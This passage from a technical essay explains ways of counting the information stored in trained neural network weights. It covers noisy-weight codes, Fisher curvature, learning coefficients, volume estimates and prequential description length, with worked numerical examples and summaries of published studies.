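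The formula gives the same 2.303 nats as the earlier example. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a precision of 10,000. The prior with s = 0.1 supplies 100 of that, so H/β must be 9,900. Then I + (s²/β)H is 100, and half its natural logarithm is 2.303. With β = 1, the noise raises the loss over the whole training set by 0.495 nats, or 0.71 bits.

### Flat directions and the curve over β

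For a direction in which H has curvature h, the ratio r = s²h/β compares the precision required by the data with the precision of the prior. If the trained weights sit at the centre of the prior, the direction contributes ½[ln(1 + r) − r/(1 + r)] nats. A ratio of 10,000 gives 5.9 bits, a ratio of 100 gives 2.6, a ratio of 1 gives 0.14 and a ratio of 0.01 gives 0.00004. A million directions with a ratio of 0.01 contribute only 36 bits in total. The log-determinant alone would give about 7,200 bits, so reporting only that term overstates the contribution of flat directions.

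The distance term can overstate the information written by training far more. If the prior has mean zero and a million weights remain at random initial values drawn from that prior, the term adds half a nat per weight, or about 720,000 bits in total, all of it from initialisation. The analyst can remove this contribution by centring the prior on the initial weights, which the receiver can rebuild from a seed. Alternatively, the analyst can optimise the mean of Q as well as its width, which moves the mean back to the centre of the prior in any direction the loss does not constrain.

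The ratio r contains β, so a direction that is flat at one tolerance can be steep at another. For example, an imaginary network has a million directions, all centred on the prior. At β = 1, a thousand of them have a ratio of 10,000 and the other 999,000 have a ratio of 0.01.

| β | Bits in the weights | Rise in training loss from the noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,600 | 79,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 7,900 |
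| 0.01 | 148,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.0001 | 2,600,000 | 71 |

The weights are the same in all four rows, but the count rises 25-fold between β = 1 and β = 0.01, almost entirely because the nearly flat directions begin to contribute. As β shrinks further, every direction with nonzero curvature gains half a bit each time β halves, so the count grows without limit.

At β = 1, a bit in the weights counts the same as a bit of loss, and the total message is as short as it can be. Achille and colleagues treat the whole curve as the result, rather than the single number at β = 1, because in a typical deep network the description of the weights at that point is far longer than the labels. A million weights at 2.8 bits each take 2.8 million bits, about 17 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels. A message that long shows only that this code is a poor way to send the labels.

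Using independent noise for each weight can also inflate the total number of bits. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by a, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by b. Only the product ab matters for positive inputs, so raising a slightly and lowering b by the same proportion changes almost nothing. Suppose both weights are 1 and each has a ratio of 100 taken alone. The total for the pair is 5.2 bits with independent noise, but 3.1 bits with noise that lets a and b vary together, because that noise can be large in the direction that barely changes ab. Hinton and van Camp knew that their method overestimates the bits in correlated weights, and they expected training to push the weights towards independence.

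### Fisher information as a stand-in for curvature

The second-derivative matrix H of a large network is hard to compute, and it can have negative entries that break the formula when training has not reached a minimum. Researchers usually replace it with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a model's predictions change when its weights change slightly. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ per example. Researchers estimate F by running an input through the network, drawing a label from the predicted probabilities, and taking the outer product of the gradient of that label's log-probability with itself. If the network gets nearly every training example right, H is close to the number of examples times F. Doubling the data while F stays the same therefore adds about half a bit to every steep direction.

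F is calculated from the inputs and the network, without the true labels. It therefore measures how sensitive the trained network's behaviour is to changes in its weights, not how much of the training set someone could recover from them.

The information stored in the weights, measured as mutual information between data and weights, is lower than the Fisher count. Achille and colleagues show that the average of D(Q‖P) over possible datasets equals the mutual information only if the prior P is the average of the resulting Qs, and is larger for any other prior. Even for a one-parameter model that estimates the average of 100 random numbers, they found that the Fisher-based upper bound exceeded the mutual information by orders of magnitude.

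They also argue that training tends to find weights that need few bits, even without an explicit penalty. Gradient descent on small batches is noisy, and the noise can knock the weights out of a valley in the loss. How long they stay there depends on the loss plus (T/2) ln det F, where T is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The second term has the same form as β times the log-determinant term, with T in the role of β, so noisier training should settle in flatter valleys. The formula assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, which is not true of gradient descent, and they rely on other researchers' extensions for the realistic case. In their one-parameter experiment, smaller batches lowered both the Fisher information and the mutual information.

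### What happens to Fisher information during training

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tracked the Fisher information of image classifiers during training on CIFAR-10. They used the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, because the full matrix was too large. In ResNet-18 the trace rose sharply at first, began to fall when accuracy on test images levelled off, and kept falling while accuracy still improved slightly. An approximate log-determinant of F followed the same pattern. They describe the rising phase as memorisation and the falling phase as forgetting.

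The rise coincided with the period when the network was most vulnerable to bad data. In a separate experiment, Achille, Rovere and Soatto blurred the training images at the start and then trained for 160 more passes through the sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network ended with a higher error, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Forty passes of blur did the most damage around pass 30 and hardly any late in training. Temporarily turning the images upside down did no lasting harm. Networks that had started on blurred images kept a higher Fisher trace even after the images became sharp. The researchers suggest that the blur had forced these networks to memorise labels case by case.

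These curves do not measure bits, because a trace is not a code length. One direction with curvature 1,000 has the same trace as a thousand directions with curvature 1, but with s²/β set to 1, the log-determinant is 5 bits in the first case and 500 in the second. The log-determinant follows a similar trend, so the fall is less likely to be an artefact of the trace, but calculating a total in bits would also require a prior and a value of β.

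The fall does not always happen either. When Achille and colleagues later trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points on a plane, the log-determinant grew during training as the boundary between the classes became more complicated, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature.

For larger models, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measured more directly how much precision the weights need. They compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many points in training, until each model's loss rose by a set amount. They compared the results with an estimate of the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. Models with larger coefficients were harder to compress. When they compressed by rounding the weights, compressibility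 in bits was linearly related to the coefficient over much of training.

This supports the general idea that the information in a trained network is reflected in how precisely its weights must be specified. It supports the curvature formula less strongly, because Urdshals and colleagues argue that in neural networks the leading term in the number of bits comes from redundant directions, where the quadratic approximation fails.

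### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected to all measures based on the shape of the valley. Many networks use rectified units, which pass positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights entering such a layer by 10 and dividing all the weights leaving it by 10 changes the shape of the valley but not the network's output, so its accuracy on new data stays the same.

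Suppose the two-weight network must map an input of 1 to an output of 1, with a loss of ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the curvature is 1 for each weight, and the trace is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the curvature is 0.01 for a and 100 for b, and the trace is 100.01. A larger factor would raise the trace further, so rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

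Dinh and colleagues prove that this holds for the largest curvature in any direction, at any minimum whose second derivatives are not all zero. The connected region of nearly equal loss around any minimum of such a network with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume, because it extends along all the rescaled copies. Measuring flatness by volume therefore makes all these minima equally flat.

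The reply uses a fact that Dinh and colleagues state themselves, that KL divergence does not change when the weights are rewritten in new units, as long as P and Q both change with them. If the prior has a general covariance S instead of s²I, the log-determinant term is ½ ln det(I + SH/β). A linear change of the weights by a matrix A turns S into ASAᵀ and H into A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹, so SH becomes ASHA⁻¹ and the determinant stays the same. In the two-weight network with β = 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the term is 0.79 bits. The rescaling changes the prior variances to 100 and 0.01 but leaves the term the same.

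If the prior stays fixed while the weights change, the term rises to 3.3 bits, and the distance term rises from 1.4 bits to 72. An analyst who compares two separately trained networks under one fixed prior therefore can't rely on the invariance. But the sender can choose any of the rescaled copies and will send the one that takes the fewest bits. The higher figure is a valid description length for the same function, but it is longer than necessary, and the shortest length over all copies is a better estimate. A fixed prior also removes the problem of infinite volume, since its probabilities add up to one however far the region extends.

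The count of bits does not depend on whether flat networks do better on new data, which is disputed. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), sharp and flat networks both generalised perfectly on synthetic tasks. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure of flatness that does not change when the weights are rescaled.

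Rescaling does matter when interpreting raw Fisher curves such as those from the critical-period experiments. The convolutional network in which Achille, Rovere and Soatto compared layers uses batch normalisation, which resets the scale of each layer's signals. Doubling the weights that feed such a layer leaves the output unchanged and divides their curvature by four. Part of any rise or fall in the Fisher trace could therefore come from weights shrinking or growing during training, and an experimenter would have to track the size of the weights to separate this effect from other changes.

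## Counting bits from the volume of good solutions

The curvature formula assumes that the loss around a trained network is quadratic. Measuring the volume of good solutions directly avoids that assumption. A solution is good if it raises the average loss per example by no more than a tolerance ε. If V(ε) is the share of the prior probability on good solutions, restricting the prior to them takes −log₂ V(ε) bits. This is selected information, except that it allows a tolerance instead of requiring a perfect fit.

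A natural choice of tolerance is 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the dataset. If two networks differ by 1/n in average loss, their total losses on the dataset differ by one nat, which is barely enough to tell them apart.

### Half a logarithm per parameter

In classical statistics, the data determine all d of a model's parameters. The loss rises as the square of the distance from the best setting, so each parameter can move by an amount proportional to √ε before the loss rises by ε. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2), and setting ε to 1/n gives (d/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. For example, 10,000 tosses of a biased coin determine its bias to within about 0.01. Writing the bias to that precision takes 6.6 bits, half of log₂ 10,000.

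For a trillion training tokens, the formula gives 19.9 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 trillion bits, more than its 16-bit file contains and over five times its storage capacity as estimated from random strings. The formula assumes that the data determine every weight to about one part in a million, but the weights of large networks can move in many directions with almost no effect.

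The obvious symmetries explain little of this slack. A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has two million weights. Rescaling the weights on either side of each hidden unit leaves the function unchanged, but this gives only 1,000 directions in which the weights can move freely. The hidden units can also be reordered in 1,000! ways, which saves about 8,500 bits. Bernstein and Yue examined an older method that accounts only for these reorderings, and found that for wide networks it reduces to counting parameters.

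### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, covers models in which different weights can produce the same function. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, halving the tolerance costs λ bits. In the classical case λ is d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller.

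*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses that each have two weights. The coefficient is 1 for w₁² + w₂². It is 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴, because the low-loss region extends along both axes. Tightening the loss tolerance by a factor of a trillion takes 40 more bits in the first case and 10 more in the second.

The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² has a coefficient of 1/2 because the loss depends only on the product ab. The coefficient is the same at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the curvatures differ greatly. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters the coefficient, so the rescaling objection to flatness measures does not apply to it. The proof covers only this exponent, not the volume at any particular tolerance.

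A network can have many minima with different coefficients λ, and the one that gives the shortest message depends on the amount of data. For n tokens, the message length in nats is n times the loss per token plus λ ln n. Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 100 and another has a coefficient of 1,000 but a loss lower by 0.01 nats per token. The simpler solution gives the shorter message up to about 1.3 million tokens, and the more complex one does beyond that. More data can therefore justify writing more bits into the weights.

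### Estimating the coefficient with a noisy walk

Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for only a few architectures. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, and for some networks with one hidden layer. For other models, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, the value of λ around one set of trained weights.

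The method of Lau and colleagues starts at the trained weights w* and takes a random walk. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the weights back slightly towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*),

where β, the inverse temperature, is 1/ln n in the theory. A larger β keeps the walk closer to low-loss settings.

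In a quadratic bowl, the noise raises the loss by 1/(2nβ) in each curved direction, no matter how steep it is. Each curved direction therefore adds ½ to the estimate, so d of them add d/2. A completely flat direction adds nothing.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the known coefficients. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. They had no exact value for ResNet-18, so they could only compare estimates between runs.

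The random walk is not guaranteed in general to reach the right distribution. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show that the usual convergence proofs don't apply to deep linear networks, because the proofs assume a limit on gradient growth that these networks exceed. Every sampler they tested could give accurate averages at some step size, but the ordinary walk underestimated the coefficient at the most redundant solutions, and versions that adapt the step size for each weight overestimated it at less redundant ones. On a small language model, the ordinary walk could return plausible but wrong values without warning. RMSProp, an adaptive version, was more stable and failed visibly when the step size was too large.

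### Does the coefficient predict compression?

Urdshals and colleagues connect the coefficient λ to a two-part code. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of models, spaced so that every possible model is within about 1/n of one on the list. Each listed model's code length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of weight space that behaves almost the same way, so models that occupy more space get shorter codes. They prove that the whole message exceeds the ideal code for someone who already knows the true source of the data by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term.

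The proof assumes independent examples from a source that the network can represent exactly. A less formal argument suggests that rounding needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. To test this on the saved Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues limited the weights to a range, divided that range into equal steps, and looked for the fewest steps that kept the rise in loss below 0.5.

Straight-line fits of the number of steps against the estimated coefficient had R² values of at least 0.98 after some of the saved models were excluded. The formula predicts a straight line for bits, which are the logarithm of the number of steps, so these fits do not test it directly. Both quantities also mostly rose during training, and plotting the number of steps against training time gave similar curves. The results show that the coefficient tracks compressibility within a training run, but not that it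 does so better than training time.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

- Splitting weight matrices into smaller factors mostly became harder as the coefficient rose, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.
- Noise proportional to each weight behaved largely as expected. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern, probably because the weights changed in magnitude during training.
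- Removing attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, gave curves too jagged to compare with the coefficient.

The estimated coefficients were also only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. A coefficient of 300 and a trillion tokens would give λ log₂ n of about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. That is enough to store only about 1,300 founding years at 9 bits each. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the main problems with the method.

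The sampling settings probably explain much of the shortfall. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, because sampling at the theoretical temperature was unstable, and used a pull towards w* of strength 300. In the quadratic approximation, a direction with curvature h per token then adds ½ × h/(h + 10) to the estimate instead of ½, so only directions with curvature well above 10 count almost fully. The 10 is the pull strength divided by nβ, and it would be about a billion times smaller at the theoretical temperature with a trillion tokens.

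### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of good solutions. They start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original network's by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate how much of the initialisation distribution lies inside this boundary.

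For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the chance of drawing such a network at random to be 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. The table compares this with other counts for a model of the same size, assuming a trillion training tokens.

| Count | Total bits | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct volume estimate | 1.2 billion | 39 |
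| Classical formula, (d/2) log₂ n | 620 million | 19.9 |
| Storage size at 16 bits | 500 million | 16 |
| Capacity for random strings | 110 million | 3.6 |
| λ log₂ n with a coefficient of 300 | 12,000 | 0.0004 |

The direct estimate is probably far too high because, in 31 million dimensions, a few very long directions account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are. The count may also include changes in weight size that had little to do with the data.

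When they varied the tolerance ε, the volume changed as the classical formula predicts, with an exponent of half the number of parameters. They suggest that using KL divergence or a Gaussian prior may explain why this exponent is much larger than the learning coefficients. Sampling along random lines could also produce this result by itself, because almost every random line has some component in a steep direction, which makes the distance to the boundary grow as √ε.

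Comparisons between networks are more informative than the totals. The estimated volume shrank as Pythia trained, so the number of bits grew. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do well on its training set and badly on a separate set of images. It ended with a smaller volume than a normal network, so the one that generalised worse needed more bits.

### Counting functions instead of weights

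Bernstein and Yue work with the network's outputs instead of the geometry of weight space. When a network is infinitely wide and its weights are random, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The architecture and the inputs determine the correlations. If the sign of the output gives a yes-or-no label, fitting n labels means drawing outputs with the right n signs. The region with one pattern of signs is called an orthant, the n-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant. The information content is minus the logarithm of the probability that the outputs fall in the orthant with the right signs.

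With two images and uncorrelated outputs, each pattern of signs has probability 1/4, so any labelling takes 2 bits. If the correlation is 0.9, giving both images the same specified label takes 1.2 bits and giving them different specified labels takes 3.8. An architecture that already treats the images alike needs less information to give them the same label.

Likewise, for n images, uncorrelated outputs need n bits, one per label, which amounts to memorisation. If outputs are perfectly correlated within each class and perfectly opposed between classes, one bit is enough for any number of images, because training only has to determine which class gets which sign.

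Bernstein and Yue use this count to bound the average error on new cases over all networks that fit the training data, weighted by the prior. With I measured in nats, the average error is at most

(I + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets. For 1,000 labels, 50 bits of information and δ = 0.01, the limit is 4.7%. For 1,000 bits it is above 50%, which is no better than guessing.

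They estimate I by random sampling and derive an upper limit of n/5 nats plus a term that depends on the correlations. The formula for this limit is simple, but because of the n/5 term it can never guarantee an error below about 18%. In tests on MNIST digits, the sampled estimate ranked the tasks correctly from easy to impossible. The error bounds on the learnable tasks were well above the actual errors but below the error rate of guessing, which the bound for random labels exceeded.

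These results describe a typical network that fits the training data, so they apply to gradient descent only if it finds fairly typical solutions. The calculation also requires the correlation between every pair of examples. For a trillion tokens, that would be a table with 10²⁴ entries.

### Constants, priors and architectures

The formula λ log n gives the leading term as the amount of data grows without limit. For a finite dataset, the constant it leaves out can be much larger. For example, a constant of half a bit per parameter comes to 3.5 billion bits in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, far more than the 12,000 bits from a λ of 300.

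The constant can be large, and its size depends on what counts as one example. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window of text as one example, to satisfy the assumption of independent data. A trillion tokens make about 490 million windows of 2,048 tokens, so counting windows instead of tokens lowers the classical cost from 19.9 to 14.4 bits per parameter. The dataset is the same, so the 5.5-bit difference moves into the constant.

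The prior also affects only the constant, not the learning coefficient, provided it gives some probability to the region around the solution. Making the prior ten times wider adds 3.3 bits for each weight that the data determine, or about 100 million bits if they determine all 31 million weights in the smaller Pythia model.

The coefficient depends on the architecture. In an example from Lau and colleagues, a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 when the target is the simple function and 1/16 when it is the table. If the two functions differ by about 1, getting the squared error below one in a trillion takes 23 bits for the simple function and 2.5 bits for the table. The table takes fewer bits because its random entries are already part of the model,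 so training only has to set w to select it.

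## Counting bits from the loss curve

Weight noise, curvature and volume all describe a finished network. We can also count bits from the loss during training, because the loss on an example the network has not yet trained on equals the number of bits needed to encode the answer using the network's predictions.

### Sending a network without its weights

As in a two-part code, the sender has the inputs and labels of a training set and the receiver has only the inputs. Here both also have identical copies of a network and follow the same training recipe, including the order of the examples, the step sizes and the random seed. The sender uses the network to predict the first label, then transmits the true label in a number of bits equal to the network's loss on it. The receiver uses its own copy to decode the label. Both then train on that example, which keeps the copies identical, and repeat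 the process for the next label.

After the last label, the receiver has the complete training set and can carry out any further passes through the data that the recipe calls for. The receiver ends up with exactly the sender's weights, although the sender transmitted none of them. This is prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), which goes back to work by A. P. Dawid in 1984. The total length of the message is

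L_preq = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; i),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after the first i − 1 examples, ℓ(θ; i) is the loss in bits of weights θ on example i, and the sum runs over all n examples. For a network that trains as the labels arrive, this is the area under the loss curve of the first pass. The block-by-block code of Blier and Ollivier is a slower version of the same protocol.

Anyone who has the inputs and the training recipe can rebuild the weights exactly from the encoded labels, so the length of that message is an upper limit on the weights' description length. The 45,300 bits that Blier and Ollivier needed for the CIFAR-10 labels therefore also describe a network with 93.3% accuracy. The uncompressed network they list for comparison has similar accuracy and about 13 million weights, and 45,300 bits spread over that many weights is about 0.003 bits per weight.

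### What to subtract from the message

The message covers both the labels and the model. To isolate the model's share, the analyst subtracts the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has a good model. The three definitions in use differ in what they subtract.

- Regret = L_preq − Σ ℓ(θ\*; i), where θ\* stands for the final weights. It subtracts the final network's loss on the training examples.
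- Surplus description length = L_preq − n·L_min. It subtracts the lowest average loss on new data that any setting of the weights could reach. Whitney and colleagues introduced it in 2021.
- Excess description length (EDL) = L_preq − n·L_test(θ\*). It subtracts the final network's average loss on new data.

Donoway and colleagues proposed EDL partly because nobody knows L_min for a large network. EDL can't exceed surplus description length, because the final network's loss can't be lower than L_min. The definitions also imply that regret equals EDL plus n times the gap between test loss and training loss.

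The simplest case is a learner that has to find a rule. Suppose that 1,000 yes-or-no labels follow one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and that the learner gives each possible label a probability equal to the share of remaining rules that predict it. If every input splits the remaining rules in half, the loss is 1 bit on each of the first ten labels and zero on the rest. Uneven splits change the loss on individual labels but not the total. The loss on each label is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that label shortens the list of remaining rules. The list always shrinks from 1,024 to 1, so the losses add up to 10 bits.

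Learning the bias of a coin is different because the tosses stay unpredictable. A simple learner can estimate the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). Encoding 1,000 tosses of a fair coin with these estimates takes 1,003.9 bits on average. Someone who knew the coin was fair would need 1,000, so the surplus description length is 3.9 bits. Regret is 4.7 bits because the final estimate fits the chance excess of heads or tails in these tosses and so encodes them in 0.7 bits less than 1,000. EDL is 3.2 bits because the final estimate is slightly wrong about the coin and would use 0.7 extra bits on the next 1,000 tosses. All three are close to the classical figure for one parameter, which is half of log₂ 1,000, or 5 bits.

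| 1,000 labels | L_preq (bits) | Regret | Surplus | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one of 1,024 rules | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tosses of a fair coin of unknown bias | 1,003.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Coin-toss labels for images, memorised | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

These values are averages, and a single dataset can give a quite different result. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the message length for 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 30 bits, so a single measurement of EDL can easily be far from a true value of 3 bits. Regret varies much less because it compares two codes for the same tosses. Donoway and colleagues show that the standard deviation of EDL grows as the square root of the number of examples, and suggest reporting this standard deviation alongside the EDL.

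### Why prequential codes beat noisy weights

Before 2018, researchers usually estimated the description length of a neural network with the variational code, the noisy-weights message that Hinton and van Camp used. One advantage of this code is that it separates out the weights' share of the total, D(Q‖P). *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses that share to measure the complexity of probes, small classifiers that test what a network's internal signals encode.

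The variational code gave much longer messages than prequential coding, although Blier and Ollivier had expected short ones because training under it minimises the message length directly. On MNIST the best variational message took 22,000 or 24,000 bits (they give both figures), and the best prequential message took 4,100. On CIFAR-10 the best variational message took 89,000 bits and the best prequential message took 45,300. The networks with the shortest variational messages were small, and the best of them on CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 70% of new images correctly.

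Classical theory doesn't predict such a gap. When the data determine every parameter, both codes need the entropy of the labels plus (d/2) log₂ n bits, apart from a constant. But the data don't determine every parameter of a deep network. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimiser may have found poor values for the noise, or that independent Gaussian noise on each weight may be too crude to describe the set of good weights. The curvature calculations support the second suggestion, since independent noise counts bits twice for weights that matter only in combination. The choice of prior probably didn't cause the gap, because several priors gave similar results. Blier and Ollivier also leave open the possibility that even the ideal Bayesian code, which averages the predictions of all weight settings under the prior, is longer than the prequential one.

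Anything that helps a network learn from few examples also shortens the message in prequential coding. The same architecture gave a much shorter message with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and batch normalisation than without them.

### Memorised labels and rare facts

The last row of the table is for a network that memorises 1,000 coin-toss labels. In the first pass each label takes 1 bit, because earlier labels don't help predict later ones. Further passes add nothing to the message, since the receiver already has the labels, but they reduce the training loss to zero, so regret is 1,000 bits. New labels still take 1 bit each, so EDL is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

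A capacity test on the same network would also give 1,000 bits, exactly the bits that EDL excludes. Both figures are correct because the network stores 1,000 bits about its training set and none about the process that produces new labels.

Donoway and colleagues recommend checking EDL measurements by training on random labels, which should give an EDL near zero. Their proof assumes that the network keeps guessing evenly on inputs it has not trained on, but a network that memorises its training data may become confident on new inputs too. If it gives 90% probability to one answer on every new input, its test loss is 1.74 bits per label and EDL falls to −737 bits. They accept that EDL can be negative when training continues long after test loss is lowest, and interpret a negative value as a sign that training has made predictions worse.

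EDL also undercounts storage when the labels are true but rarely repeat. In another of their toy models, each example states one of K facts at random. A new fact takes Δ bits, and a fact the network has already trained on takes none. After n examples the expected EDL is

KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 1,000 facts of 10 bits each, the totals are:

| Examples | Facts learned | Bits stored (equal to regret) | EDL (bits) |
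|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 952 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 6,321 | 2,642 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 9,933 | 9,596 |

After 100 examples the network has stored 952 bits, but nine out of ten test questions are about facts it has never trained on, so the test loss stays high and EDL subtracts most of the total. EDL grows by more with each example until there are about 1.8 examples for each fact, and then by less. Donoway and colleagues expect this kind of rise when training teaches a network something new, and a steady fall when training only brings out an ability it already had, and they have tested this in fine-tuning.

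For the same reason, a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs saves only 0.01 bits per input on average. Early in training, most of the EDL can also come from the format of the answers ("The answer is 7" instead of "7"), so they advise scoring only the tokens that carry the answer.

### Whether the area acts as a price

If the area above the final loss measures how many bits it takes to describe a model, it should help predict which model a network will learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large numbers. Each image contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark. To estimate the bits needed for a model that uses one clue, they shuffled all the other clues, trained networks on growing amounts of this data, and took the area between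 the loss curve and its final level.

For a network that relies on a given clue, the message length is the number of bits needed to describe the clue plus n times the remaining loss per image. For small n, the shortest message comes from an unreliable clue that takes few bits to describe, such as colour, and for larger n it comes from a more accurate clue that takes more bits. Marty and colleagues calculated the dataset size at which the shortest message changes from one clue to another, then trained networks on the full images to find where they switched. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

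The experiment supports using the area to measure how many bits one particular kind of learner needs to learn a model. Marty and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm can contain prior knowledge that reduces the bits needed for some models. Pretraining on related data should reduce the bits needed for a complex model in the same way, because the starting weights already contain part of it.

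### From regret to information in the weights

Every bit of a prequential message encodes a label, yet the receiver ends up with the weights. Blier and Ollivier interpreted regret as the information that the trained weights contain about the data, but did not prove it. Yang and colleagues give a theorem. They hold the inputs fixed and consider all the labels that the source of the data might have produced, together with the weights that training would have reached in each case. If one condition holds, then on average

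regret ≥ I(labels; weights) + D(P‖Q_preq).

Here I is the mutual information, P gives the true probabilities of the labels, and Q_preq gives the probabilities the network assigned as it learned. With a fixed seed, I is also the average description length of the weights, where the prior is the distribution of weights that training would produce across all possible labels. With random batches or dropout, I is that length minus the bits that only record the randomness, by the bits-back argument.

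This prior already includes the true pattern in the labels. When the labels follow one fixed rule without noise, the inputs determine them, and a run with a fixed seed can reach only one set of weights. The description length is then zero, even if the learner needed 10 bits to find the rule. Those 10 bits appear in the D(P‖Q_preq) term.

It follows from the definitions that average regret is exactly the sum of two terms. The first is D(P‖Q_preq), the extra loss from not knowing the pattern at the start. The second is the noise that training has fitted, which is the entropy of the labels minus the final training loss. The two terms are 3.9 and 0.7 bits for the fair coin, and 0 and 1,000 bits for the memorised labels. The theorem therefore limits how much the weights retain about the random part of the labels, and the information about the pattern is in the first term.

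The condition requires the final network to give the full set of training labels at least as much probability as someone would who knew the inputs and final weights and worked backwards through the training algorithm. Yang and colleagues say that it fails when a network underfits or memorises too strongly, and that nobody can check it directly. For example, if a network gives each of 1,000 memorised coin-toss labels a probability of 0.999, it gives the whole set a probability of only 0.37. Someone working backwards from the weights could identify the labels almost with certainty, so the condition fails.

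Failures of this kind may be common, because with a fixed seed and millions of weights, the low-order digits of the weights will probably be enough to identify the labels. But the weights can't hold more information about the labels than the labels' entropy, and L_preq is at least that entropy on average. Regret therefore underestimates the information in the weights by at most the final training loss, which is 1.4 bits out of 1,000 in the example. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the theorem adds little to the fact that weights can't hold more information about the labels than the labels contain.

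Yang and colleagues compared regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. They used 540 residual networks trained on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with varying depth, weight decay and batch size. The Pearson correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. An estimate of the mutual information between training set and weights, which requires fitting a probability distribution over millions of weights, had correlations of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. In 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, regret's correlations with the gap were also above 0.9. Three of the 99 had negative regret because strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%.

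These correlations are weak evidence for the theorem because regret per example is the sum of EDL per example and the gap between test and training loss. Each block of labels is held-out data when the network predicts it, although Yang and colleagues present regret as a signal that needs no held-out data.

They also convert regret into limits on test error. The proof requires adding the number of bits needed to specify which images were in the training set, about 24,000 for 15,000 training and 10,000 test images. This term alone makes the limits so loose that they allow an error on every test image, however small the regret.

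### Order, step size and extra passes

The length of the message depends on the course of training as well as on the final network. Donoway and colleagues show that if the examples are independent draws from one source, reordering them doesn't change the average length, though it changes the length for any particular dataset. They advise using the same order when comparing runs, or averaging over several orders. The result doesn't cover deliberately chosen orders, such as easy examples first.

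The optimiser matters more. In one of their examples, a linear model is trained with two step sizes, one ten times the other. Both runs can reach the same final weights, but the run with small steps predicts badly for longer, so it has a longer message and a higher EDL. Similarly, a learner that guessed at even odds for 100 labels before settling on the right one of 1,024 rules would use 100 bits instead of 10 and end up in the same state. The extra 90 bits come from slow learning and are not stored in the final weights.

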